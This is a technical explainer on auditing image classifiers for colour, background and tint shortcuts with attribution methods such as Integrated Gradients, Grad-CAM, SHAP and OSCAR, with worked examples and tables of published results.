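| Integrated Gradients | Share of the score difference from a baseline | Each channel of each pixel | Baseline, number of steps | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Grad-CAM | Where patterns that raise the class score are present | Coarse grid, often 14 by 14 | Layer | One forward and part of a backward pass |
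| LRP | Share of the score, divided backwards | Each channel of each pixel | Rule and constants for each layer | One forward and one backward pass |
| Occlusion | Drop in score when a patch disappears | Patch | Patch size, spacing, fill colour | One run per position: 169 for a 32-pixel patch that moves 16 pixels at a time over a 224-pixel image |
| LIME | Weight of a segment in a local linear model | Segment | Segmentation, fill colour, number of copies | One run per copy, often hundreds or thousands |
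| SHAP | Average effect of adding a feature | Whatever the auditor defines as a feature | Features, meaning of "absent", number of samples | n runs for each sampled order of n features |

### Combining the three colour channels

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP each give three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel, but a heatmap shows only one. There are several common ways to combine the three. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early paper on gradient maps, kept the largest absolute value. Sundararajan and colleagues summed the signed values. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* took the absolute value of that sum, and Clark and colleagues averaged the absolute values.

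A very small classifier shows how each choice affects colour. Let the image have 2 by 2 pixels, all brown with RGB values (0.6, 0.4, 0.2), and let the score be the mean red value minus the mean green value, here 0.2. The score depends only on colour. Rearranging the pixels or adding the same amount to all three channels doesn't change it.

Raising one pixel's red value by a small amount raises the mean by a quarter of that amount, so each pixel's gradient is (0.25, −0.25, 0). The table also shows Integrated Gradients with three plain baselines.

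| Scores for one pixel | Red | Green | Blue | Signed sum | Mean absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.083 |
| Integrated Gradients, white baseline | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.083 |
| Integrated Gradients, grey baseline (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.017 |

The signed sum of the channel gradients is zero at every pixel, so the map is blank, as if the classifier ignored the image. Combining their absolute values instead gives a uniform map. A classifier that used only average brightness would also give a uniform map, and the two maps would look identical once scaled for display. Neither way of combining the channels shows that the classifier relies entirely on colour, but the separate red and green gradients do, because they are equal and opposite.

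Integrated Gradients does better with the signed sum. Four pixels at 0.05 each add up to 0.2, which is the full score because all three baselines are greys with a score of zero, but the map is still flat. The scores for the separate channels depend on the baseline. Red has a positive score with a black baseline because there is more of it than in black, while green has the positive score with a white baseline because a lack of green raises the output. An auditor who reported from the third row that "the classifier responds to green" would be describing the baseline as much as the classifier.

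Grad-CAM works from a network's feature maps, which have no separate colour channels. Suppose this classifier were a network whose only feature map held red minus green for each pixel. Each cell would contain 0.2, the feature map's weight would be 0.25, and the Grad-CAM map would be 0.05 everywhere. In a real network, the early layers mix red, green and blue into hundreds of patterns before Grad-CAM is applied, and its formula cannot separate them again.

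One way around this is to blank a colour channel of the photograph and compute the Grad-CAM map again. *Mitigating Pretraining-Induced Attention Asymmetry in 2D+ Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation* (2025) used this variant, along with gradients and occlusion, on networks that outline structures in microscope images. All three methods indicated that the networks persistently weighted their input channels unequally. The paper's title attributes the imbalance to pretraining, the earlier training on other images that most networks receive. An auditor who finds that red scores exceed blue ones therefore needs a comparison, such as a control model with the same pretraining, before attributing the difference to a colour cue in the leaf photographs.

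*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (Ma, Yang and Townsend, 2026) presents a version of SHAP that scores each colour channel separately from the start. It divides the image into a grid and treats the channels within one cell as the players, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Three channels give only eight combinations per cell, so a 16-by-16 grid takes 2,048 runs. The three scores for a cell add up exactly to the effect of replacing the whole cell with the baseline. For one bird with a red belly, a green back and a blue head, each part tended to score highest in its own colour channel.

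In tests on 200 bird species, the method's rankings were better than those of Integrated Gradients at identifying the cells and channels whose removal lowered the score fastest. This comparison somewhat favours the method, because the test removed channels by replacing them with the same baseline values the method used to compute its scores. The method also did better on a different removal test, but the team ran that test only on satellite images of burned land.

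Blanking a single channel can produce unnatural colours, as can any channel-by-channel method. Removing red from the yellowing leaf described earlier changes its RGB values from (0.8, 0.7, 0.2) to (0, 0.7, 0.2), a vivid green with a hue of about 137° that may not appear on any leaf in the training set. A large drop in the virus score could therefore mean that the classifier relies on yellow, or only that it handles an unnatural green badly.

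The effects of colour can also become hard to see in a network's deeper layers. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, changed one channel of one pixel at a time in small aeroplane photographs and measured the effect on successive blocks of layers in VGG-16. The red, green and blue maps differed clearly in the first block and looked alike by the fourth. They concluded that colour has little influence in the fourth block and that the network is by then processing shape and texture.

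Miao and Matveev measured how much the overall size of a block's output changed. If more red activated one neuron and more green activated another equally strongly, the red and green maps would look the same even though the block still distinguished the colours. An auditor therefore can't rule out a colour shortcut just because the later layers give similar maps for each channel.

### The colour of the baseline disappears from the map

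Integrated Gradients multiplies every score by x_i − x′_i, the difference between the photograph and the baseline. Where the two are equal, the score is zero, whatever the classifier does with that pixel. The usual baseline is black, so the method can't give black pixels any importance. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose pixels get no attribution although they make up the object.

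This is a serious problem in images of moles. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejected the black baseline for its skin-cancer classifier because dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma. The baseline would have been so close to the lesion's colour that the lesion would have received almost no importance.

The effect is easy to calculate for a greyscale image of four pixels, with one number each. One pixel is black (0) and stands for a dark mole. The other three are light (0.8) and stand for skin. The score is 1 minus the mean brightness, so it rises only when the image gets darker. The mean is 0.6, the score is 0.4, and every pixel has a gradient of −0.25.

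| Baseline | Black pixel | Each light pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| White (1) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| The image's average brightness (0.6) | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Average of the black and white results | 0.125 | −0.075 | −0.10 |

The classifier scores the mole for its darkness, but the black baseline gives the mole no importance and the skin all of it. If the software displays absolute values, the skin appears bright around a blank mole, and the map looks like evidence of a background shortcut.

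The white baseline gives the mole five times as much importance as each skin pixel. It has the opposite weakness, because a white label or glare spot would get no importance. The average baseline separates the pixels most clearly, with the dark one raising the score and the light ones lowering it. Its attributions add up to zero because an evenly grey image of the same average brightness also scores 0.4. All four rows are correct, but each measures something different.

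LRP has no baseline setting, but according to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, its ε rule has an implicit reference of zero, because in ordinary networks it gives results close to the gradient times the input. An input of zero contributes z_ij = 0 and so gets no relevance. Special rules for the first layer can prevent this. The w² rule, one of several tried in the CLEVR-XAI study, divides relevance according to the weights alone, so a black pixel can receive some.

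Clark and colleagues showed how much attribution maps depend on whether 0 means dark or light. They repeated their watermark experiment with every image stored in reverse, so that 0 meant light and 1 meant dark. The images contained the same information, and networks trained on them were about as accurate. In the normal encoding, adding a light watermark had made all five methods assign more importance to the area under it. In the reversed encoding, adding the watermark made the LRP ε rule and Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients, assign less importance to that area. Integrated Gradients also assigned less in two of three training set-ups. The αβ rule and an older method, deconvolution, still assigned more.

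The colour that zero represents depends on how the inputs are scaled. Many networks expect normalised inputs, so the software subtracts a typical value from each channel and divides by a typical spread. Miao and Matveev used 0.5 for both, so in their network black is −1, white is 1, and zero is medium grey. An auditor who passes an array of zeros to such a network is using a grey baseline and may not notice.

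Several alternatives to a plain baseline exist. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares four:

- the image that is as far as possible from the photograph at every pixel;
- a blurred copy;
- random noise;
- the photograph with noise added.

The first never equals the photograph, but it is a kind of negative, so it still contains most of the picture. Random noise matches some pixels by accident, which leaves speckles in the map. Averaging over many noise images reduces them.

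A blurred copy is a poor baseline for finding colour cues. Blurring removes edges and fine texture but keeps broad areas of colour, so x_i − x′_i is close to zero in the middle of an evenly coloured table. It also misses an overall tint completely. Blurring does not change the 2-by-2 brown image, so every score is zero.

*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced a more general solution, expected gradients, which uses training images as baselines. Each sample picks a random training image and a random point on the path from it to the photograph, and the method averages (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i over the samples (200 in the paper's demonstration). As a result, no single colour is invisible. A tint also shows up if it differs from the typical training image, but its scores shrink if most training images share it.

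For tissue slides, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) found that a baseline of zeros could carry an unintended meaning and that a dataset-average baseline favoured the most common class. It takes its baseline from the opposite class instead, so a tumour slide is compared with patches of healthy tissue. If the two classes came from laboratories with different stains, the comparison would include the difference in stain, which an auditor would want. But the method scores patches, so its map can't separate stain from cell shape.

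Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, measured how much the choice of baseline alone changes the result. They kept the classifiers and Integrated Gradients the same, and calculated the share of attribution that fell outside the area annotators had marked as diseased.

| Baseline | Pressure recordings of the oesophagus | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
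|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| White | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred copy | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| 50 training images, averaged | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Healthy version of the same image, generated by a diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |

Geiger and colleagues count a lower share as better, and their method of generating a healthy version of each patient's image does best on this measure. That is reasonable for explaining a disease to a doctor, but an audit has to test whether the classifier uses anything outside the diseased area, and the method assumes that it does not. A perfect healthy version differs from the original only in the diseased area, so every other pixel has x_i − x′_i = 0. Geiger and colleagues prove that such pixels get no attribution, and present this as an advantage. If the classifier relied on the colour of the surrounding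 skin or on a sticker, the map would still highlight only the lesion.

### Choosing settings for a colour audit

The auditor should keep the signed scores for red, green and blue, and report each channel's total next to the map. In the 2-by-2 example with a black baseline, the totals are 0.6 for red, −0.4 for green and 0 for blue, which show the colour dependence that the flat map hides. Separate totals for the subject and the background, computed with the object mask, would help to locate a cue. The auditor should also check the order of the channels. Birchfield (2026) warns in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that the common image library OpenCV loads photographs as blue, green, red, while most other Python software expects red first. A mix-up swaps the labels on the red and blue maps, and may also give the classifier wrongly coloured photographs.

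A reasonable minimum is to use black, white and a set of training images as baselines. If a region stands out with all three, at least its prominence is not due to one baseline's colour. The auditor can then add a baseline for the suspected cue, such as the same leaf photograph with the brown table recoloured grey or the tint corrected. By completeness, the scores add up to the change in the classifier's output between the original and edited photographs, and the map shows which pixels account for that change.

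Recomputing the scores in hue, saturation and lightness brings them closer to what the auditor wants to know. Clark and colleagues trained new networks on images in this format for their lightness experiment. To audit an existing classifier, it is better to leave it unchanged and put a conversion from hue, saturation and lightness to RGB in front of it, so that the software can calculate gradients back through the conversion.

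The brown in the example has a hue of 30°, a saturation of 50% and a lightness of 40%. Shifting the hue of all four pixels to 45° halves the score, from 0.2 to 0.1. Raising the lightness to 50% increases the score to 0.25, and raising the saturation to 60% increases it to 0.24. The raw gradients are harder to compare because they depend on the units. Each pixel's gradient for hue is −0.0017 per degree, which looks negligible beside 0.125 for lightness, but it becomes −0.6 if the software stores hue on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying each gradient by a realistic change, such as the spread of hues in the training set, makes them comparable.

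Attributing a prediction to hue causes its own problems. A grey pixel has a hue gradient of zero, because changing the hue of a grey leaves it grey. A baseline of zeros has a hue of 0°, which is red, so red pixels get no attribution for their hue. A straight path from a hue of 350° to one of 10° passes through every other colour on the wheel unless the software goes through 0° instead.

The way a map is displayed can also add or remove a pattern. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* capped scores at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels wouldn't darken the rest, and the microscopy study evened out the distribution of brightness in its maps. If the software stretches each map to its own range, a nearly flat map turns into vivid noise, so all maps in an audit should share one scale. The map's colours don't represent the colours in the photograph. Sundararajan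 and colleagues drew positive scores in green and negative ones in red on photographs of the retina, where a reader could mistake the red for blood.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, arguing that a heatmap has meaning only together with its assumptions. In a leaf audit, a usable record for one map might list the output being explained (the logit for yellow leaf curl virus), the input (RGB from 0 to 1, normalised inside the model) and the method (Integrated Gradients with 200 steps, with the total attribution within 2% of the score difference). It might also list the baselines (black, white, 50 training images and a tint-corrected copy) and how the scores are displayed (signed, separate for each channel, uncapped and on one scale for all photographs).

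## Reading maps for coloured objects, backgrounds and tints

An attribution map shows where in a photograph a classifier's score comes from, but not which property of that area matters. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attention IoU* that such maps carry no information about shape, colour or texture. If a map highlights a brown table, the classifier could be responding to the brown, the grain of the wood or the table's edge. Keeping the red, green and blue scores separate narrows this down a little, but an ordinary heatmap combines them. Maps are therefore most useful for finding colour cues that lie outside the subject.

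### What each kind of colour cue looks like

| Colour cue | Typical map | What else could produce the same map |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured object beside the subject | Compact bright spot outside the subject | The object's shape, or simply its strong contrast |
| Background colour | Faint attribution across the background, or a band along its borders | Background texture, or the subject's outline |
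| Overall tint | Flat map, or a map concentrated on the subject | A classifier that uses the subject properly |
| Colour of the subject itself | Map concentrated on the subject | The subject's shape or texture |

A sticker is easy to spot in an attribution map because its influence is concentrated in a small area. Suppose a sticker covers 1% of a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, a plain table covers 80% of another the same size, and each adds 0.4 to the score. The sticker's 0.4 is spread over about 500 pixels and the table's over about 40,000, so each sticker pixel gets on average 80 times as much attribution. On a shared scale, the sticker looks bright and the table almost blank, although both add the same amount to the score.

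Occlusion can miss the table entirely, because covering one patch leaves the rest of it visible. Many of a network's early filters respond to changes in colour, so attribution for a background colour may also concentrate where the table meets the leaf or the edge of the image.

Serianni and colleagues describe three attribution maps that could result when a classifier labels a land bird over water as a waterbird. The map might highlight all the water, which suggests a background cue, or only a boat, which suggests an object cue. It might also highlight only the bird's outstretched wing, in which case the classifier is using the bird but has not learned what land birds look like in flight.

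An overall tint is the hardest cue to see in an attribution map. It covers the leaf as well as the table, so a network that responds to it may have its strongest attribution on the leaf, as a correct classifier would. The same can happen with a background cue. In an example from *Lost in Context* (2024), the attribution is on a sofa, but the lakeside setting influences the prediction. A map confined to the subject is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is sound.

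### Measuring attribution outside the subject

Judging maps by eye makes it easy to remember the striking ones. With an object mask, the auditor can calculate two numbers for every photograph, where a_i is the attribution of pixel i:

- Outside share: S = Σ |a_i| over pixels outside the mask / Σ |a_i| over all pixels
- Outside share relative to area: R = S / A, where A is the share of the image's area outside the mask

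Suppose a skin lesion fills 20% of the image and half the attribution falls outside it. The outside makes up 80% of the area, so it receives 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.63, of its proportional share. The lesion receives 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5 times its share. An average pixel in the lesion therefore has four times as much attribution as one outside, which makes the 50% outside less alarming than it sounds.

A perfectly flat map has R = 1, whether the classifier uses an overall tint or responds to nothing in particular. A value below 1 means only that the map is weighted towards the subject, and the background may still have an effect.

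Because of the absolute values, evidence against the class also counts. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure, the positive attribution inside the object divided by all the positive attribution. This measure would leave out a grey table that lowers the score for "diseased".

Coarse maps also spread attribution across an object's boundary. For example, a square lesion 100 pixels wide covers about 20% of a 224-pixel square image, and each cell of a 7 by 7 map is 32 pixels wide. If the map smears the lesion's attribution evenly over a square that extends half a cell further on every side, 43% of it lands outside the lesion, even though all of it came from the lesion. Most of the "half outside" in the earlier example could be an artefact of this smearing. Reporting the attribution in a narrow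 band around the lesion separately from that in the distant background would help reveal this.

Sielemann and colleagues found that the share of attribution inside the subject fell when they used smaller map cells, so an auditor should compare only maps with the same resolution.

Once every photograph has a score, the auditor can sort by it to decide which ones to inspect first. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) sorted images this way, by how well the attribution lined up with the object, and discovered spurious background features. For a colour audit, it would help to view the photographs with the highest outside shares side by side and check whether they have a table colour or a sticker in common.

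### From single photographs to the whole dataset

Sorting maps by one number can't separate a classifier that uses a sticker from one that uses the table. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups maps by their pattern instead. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to find the blue borders on aeroplane photographs. SpRAy computes a layer-wise relevance propagation map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size and links each one to the most similar ones. Spectral clustering then splits this network into groups. A gap in the network's eigenvalues, a list of numbers calculated from the links, suggests how many groups there are. A person looks at a few images from each group to work out what they share.

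For the older horse classifier, SpRAy separated four patterns: the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the watermark in upright photographs, and the watermark in wide photographs, where it sat in a different place. The method's main advantage is that the auditor doesn't have to suspect a watermark beforehand. But because SpRAy compares where attribution falls, it would probably group blue borders with grey ones. Recording the average colour under the brightest part of each map would help tell them apart.

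Attention-IoU, the measure that Serianni and colleagues introduced, requires a suspect. It compares a Grad-CAM map either with a mask or with the map for another label. After scaling the two so that each adds up to 1, it calculates their overlap from the values p_i and q_i at each pixel:

- Attention-IoU = Σ (p_i × q_i) / Σ [(p_i + q_i) / 2]²

Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. The table gives this measure and the simpler ones for the lesion that fills 20% of the image, assuming attribution is even within each region.

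| Map | Outside share (S) | Relative to area (R) | Attention-IoU with lesion | Attention-IoU with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the lesion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half on the lesion, half outside | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Flat | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| All on the background | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0 | 1 |

The flat map scores 0.94 against the background because most of the image is background. A high background score could therefore mean that the classifier uses the table, uses a tint, or has no clear focus.

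Serianni and colleagues tested the measure on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird cut-outs pasted onto land or water scenes. They varied the share of birds on the matching background from 50% to 100% and trained 20 networks at each level. The average overlap with the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, while accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 81% to 21%. These are relative drops of 42% and 74%, although they say the two declines match almost exactly in proportion. The measure correctly ranked the networks from less to more biased, but it doesn't indicate how much a bias will reduce accuracy.

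Comparing the maps for two labels can also reveal a difference that the label counts don't show. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, blond hair and wavy hair have similar correlations with the label "male", but the map for blond hair was closer to the map for "male". This suggests that the network used more of the face to classify hair colour. Serianni and colleagues acknowledge that two labels can also have similar maps because the network uses different features in the same place, as would always be the case for a leaf's colour and texture.

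OSCAR, from Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, adds a comparison with a control model. It uses three networks, which for a leaf audit could be:

- the disease classifier under audit;
- a control model trained to recognise the disease on data where table colour is balanced across the classes;
- a network trained on the same balanced photographs to recognise the table colour.

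OSCAR divides each map into regions, averages the attribution in each and ranks the regions from most to least important. The median rank of each region over all test images gives every network one profile. If the audited classifier uses the table colour, its profile should resemble that of the table-colour network. Some resemblance is normal, since both might rank the centre of the image highly, so OSCAR removes whatever the control model's profile can explain. With r for the correlation between two profiles, and T, C and B for the table-colour, audited and control networks, the partial correlation is:

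- r(C,T given B) = [r(C,T) − r(C,B) × r(T,B)] / √([1 − r(C,B)²] × [1 − r(T,B)²])

Suppose the audited and table-colour profiles correlate at 0.5, and each correlates at 0.7 with the control. The partial correlation is 0.02, so the control explains nearly all the resemblance. If the two profiles correlated at 0.8 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.61, and the auditor would have a reason to test the table.

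Achara and colleagues tried this with hair colour and gender in CelebA, fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. In the face and X-ray training sets, only 50 of 10,000 images broke the planted pattern. Partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97 in all three tasks, and they fell as the team added images that broke the pattern. They became negative for faces and mostly moved towards zero for X-rays. The team infers that the gender cue is in particular parts of the face, whereas the sex cue in X-rays is more spread out, perhaps because of shadows from breast tissue. They caution that the networks may not follow this human explanation.

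The same experiments show that finding a cue inside a network isn't enough to establish that the network relies on it. A simple classifier could read gender from the internal values of the biased face network with an AUROC of 98, where 50 is chance. It scored 97 on the balanced control, although that network was much more accurate on the groups that broke the pattern.

The team also used the results to change how the networks worked, weakening the regions that OSCAR linked to the shortcut and strengthening those that matched the control. For one face network, accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75%. Moving the same weights to the wrong places left it at 21% on average. On chest X-rays, the same treatment raised it from 26% to 30% for one network and slightly lowered it for another. Locating a cue therefore helped much more when the cue was in a fixed place.

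OSCAR has two limits that matter for colour. First, it assumes that the same region shows roughly the same thing in every image. This is true of cropped faces but not of leaves photographed at any angle, so the auditor would have to rotate and scale the leaves beforehand using the object masks. Second, its significance test shuffles regions as though they were independent. Blocks of 16 by 16 pixels divide a 224-pixel image into 196 regions, but the last layer of ResNet-50, one of the networks in the study, has only 49 cells, so neighbouring regions share much of their attribution. The test will therefore tend to make weak correlations look more certain than they are.

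### Methods that name the property

Some methods try to identify the colour itself. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) searches for a small part of the image that is enough to preserve the prediction and displays it in its original colours. For a standard network, what remained of school buses was mostly yellow, while minivans were reduced mostly to edges without consistent colour. The paper treats this as a first indication and tests it by swapping the colour channels and counting how many images the network still classifies correctly.

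Amara, König-Ries and Samuel (2024), in *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification*, looked for such properties in PlantVillage. They trained an InceptionV3 network that was 95% accurate on test images, then applied automated concept-based explanation (ACE), which works on one class at a time:

1. Cut the photographs into segments of similar pixels at three levels of detail.
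2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size and record the network's internal response.
3. Group segments with similar responses, discarding outliers. Each group is a candidate concept, such as brown spots or plain background.
4. Train a linear classifier to separate the group's responses from those to random images. This gives a direction in the network's internal values that stands for the concept.
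5. Calculate the share of the class's photographs in which a small step in that direction raises the class score.

The influential concepts included background segments, which were a uniform light purple for apple scab and a darker grey-brown for spider mites on tomato. An ordinary heatmap could have marked both backgrounds without showing that they differed in colour. Shadows also appeared among the influential concepts, in both healthy and diseased classes. For healthy blueberry leaves, the background scored low and patches of leaf scored high.

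The concept score in the last step measures how often a concept's effect is positive and ignores the size of the effect, so Amara and colleagues' description of a concept that scores 1 as highly influential can mislead. A purple background that raises the classifier's scab score by a trivial amount in every photograph gets a concept score of 1, while one that raises it greatly in 60% of them and lowers it slightly in the rest gets 0.6. Enlarging a piece of background until it fills the whole input also gives the network a kind of image that was absent from its training data.

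In the classes that the network recognised worst, the most influential concepts were mostly background. Amara and colleagues conclude that attention to the background contributed to the errors. These diseases may also have been hard to recognise, leading the network to rely on other parts of the image. The researchers did not change the backgrounds to distinguish between these explanations.

SemanticLens starts from the network's neurons rather than from pieces of a class's photographs. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collect the images that activate each neuron most strongly and crop them to the part that activates it. They then pass the crops through a second network, trained to match pictures with text, and average the results for each neuron. An auditor can type "red skin" and get a list of the neurons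 whose crops match. A further calculation estimates how much each neuron contributes to each diagnosis.

They applied this to a network that separates melanoma from other skin lesions. It had neurons for valid signs, such as a blue-white veil, but also for reddened skin, blue plasters and ruler scale bars. Reddened skin and plasters contributed strongly to the answer "other", while scale bars contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

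Dreyer and colleagues then removed 40 neurons they had labelled as spurious from the 512 in the layer before the output. When they added a red tint to the test images, accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by more than 20%, which suggests that the removed neurons did not carry the whole effect. Only retraining, with the affected images removed and artificial artefacts added at random, greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to redness.

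The network has only two answers, so its extra mistakes on harmless lesions must have been classifying them as "melanoma", even though the neuron for red skin had favoured "other". Knowing about that neuron was therefore not enough to predict how redness would affect the network's answers. The network may respond differently to a tint over the whole image than to inflamed skin around a lesion.

The number of nameable neurons also does not measure how much a network depends on the background. Dalal and colleagues examined plant networks and found that neuron descriptions passed their checks most often for the sugarcane dataset (40.5%), which they rate as moderately biased, and least often for the highly biased cassava dataset (19.2%).

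### Whether background attribution means a bad model

Attribution on the subject can't rule out that a classifier has learned the lighting, because the light falls on the subject too, though developers often find such maps reassuring. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026), a paper on identifying tree species from photographs of bark, reports that its "maps fall on bark, not background", but the network could still have learned the light at each site. The paper also checks the maps in other ways, and it notes that a classifier trained on photographs clustered by site could be right for the wrong reason.

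Sielemann and colleagues tested the opposite inference, that attribution on the background indicates a bad classifier. They rendered synthetic images of 82 kinds of German traffic sign in two versions, one with each sign in its likely surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and one with random surroundings. The table gives the share of positive attribution outside the sign, for networks trained on signs seen from the front.

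| Network | Kernel SHAP: random surroundings | Kernel SHAP: likely surroundings | Grad-CAM: random surroundings | Grad-CAM: likely surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 34% | 37% | 45% | 41% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 36% | 38% | 18% | 31% |
| ResNet-50 | 26% | 27% | 8% | 10% |

Training on likely surroundings usually raised the outside share, so the measure responds to a background cue. But when the surroundings were useless, the share still ranged from 8% to 45%, depending on the network and the attribution method, so no fixed threshold could separate the two kinds of training. With Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt-Small, the share was higher when the surroundings were useless.

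Much of the attribution outside the sign may come from its outline. A network can tell a triangular sign from a round one only by where the sign ends and the background begins. When the team trained networks on signs of a single shape, the share of attribution inside the sign rose by 3 to 8 percentage points. Differences in surroundings had changed that share by less than 3 points when measured with Kernel SHAP. The single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to distinguish instead of 82, so shape may not explain the whole rise.

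The networks trained on likely surroundings, which had more background attribution, were consistently more accurate on signs in likely surroundings, though by at most about 0.04 percentage points. On random surroundings they usually did slightly worse. Every network was more than 99% accurate, so the signs themselves nearly always determined the answer. The background could matter much more in a harder task.

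An image's background can be real evidence of what the object is. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that networks trained only on the backgrounds of everyday photographs were right about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing, and that classifiers could be misled when an object appeared on the background of another class. Using the background may be reasonable for a wildlife camera that stays in one forest, but a leaf classifier that learned to rely on the tables in one laboratory's photographs will lose that evidence when it is used on a farm.

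Some evidence also necessarily lies outside the mask. Dermatologists check whether a mole has a ragged border, which they can see only by comparing the mole with the skin next to it. Leaf shape likewise depends on the outline. This is another reason to measure attribution separately in a narrow band around the subject, since attribution there needs a different explanation from attribution farther into the background.

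A background region that is bright on the map may not have raised the score for that particular photograph. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) examined contextual objects such as the flag on a flagpole. The SHAP average includes versions of the image with little else visible, and in those the flag raised the score. When the rest of the image already gave strong evidence of a flagpole, adding the flag lowered the score from 9.87 to 7.05. A brown table could likewise raise the score when the leaf is blurred but add nothing when the symptoms are clear.

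The outside share is more useful when compared with that of a control model of the same design, using the same attribution method and photographs. If a leaf classifier has 37% of its attribution outside the leaf and the control has 34%, the auditor has to explain the 3-point difference. Retraining both networks a few times would show whether a gap that small is stable. Clark and colleagues found that maps follow conspicuous features largely regardless of what a network has learned, so even a stable gap is not enough to judge the classifier. It is a reason to change the table colour and measure the prediction.

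## How far an attribution map can be believed

An attribution map can fail to show a shortcut that the classifier uses, or it can highlight a cue that the classifier never learned to use. Both errors are hard to count on an ordinary classifier because nobody knows for certain what it relies on. Researchers therefore plant a cue in the training images, confirm that the network depends on it, and check whether the maps show it.

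### Tags, stripes and blur in X-rays and dog photographs

Adebayo and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 on three tasks. Their networks sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development, graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and recognised ten breeds of dog. The team added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added the tag to images of the stage just before puberty.

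To confirm that a network depended on the signal, they calculated a spurious score. It uses only images that lack the signal and that the network assigns to some other class:

- Spurious score = images that switch to the linked class once they carry the signal / all images tested

Suppose a network assigns 160 hand X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty. If pasting in the tag changes its answer to "pre-puberty" for 144 of them, its score is 0.90. The team called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The comparison therefore leaves out networks that depend only partly on a signal, as many real networks do.

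They then measured how similar pairs of maps were, using structural similarity (SSIM), which compares images patch by patch and gives 1 for identical ones. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. There were four comparisons:

- Known signal: the spurious network's map of an image with the signal, against an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
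- Unknown signal: the spurious and normal networks' maps of an image without the signal. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert an auditor who didn't know what to look for.
- False alarm: the two networks' maps of an image with the signal. A high value is bad, because the normal network looks spurious.
- False alarm against the ideal: the normal network's map of an image with the signal, against the map that marks only the signal. A high value is again bad.

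The table gives the results for hand X-rays. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the pixels.

| Comparison | Tag: gradient | Tag: Integrated Gradients | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: gradient | Blur: Integrated Gradients | Blur: guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
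| Unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| False alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The maps showed the tag moderately well when the network relied on it, but they also tended to show it when the network did not. On the dog photographs, the maps for the two cases were almost impossible to tell apart. The plain gradient map resembled the tag-only map slightly more for normal networks (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). Guided backpropagation was best at finding a known tag but was also the worst method for false alarms.

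The maps failed on the blurred background even when the signal was known. None of the three signals was a colour, but blur most resembles a background colour or an overall tint because it covers a large area and has no outline of its own.

The results for unknown signals are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert a practitioner, but similarity scores of 0.35 and 0.37 are weak on their own scale, so the maps of spurious and normal networks did look different. Only the guided backpropagation results clearly support the conclusion. Judging whether the other differences mean anything would also require comparing the maps of two normal networks that started from different random weights.

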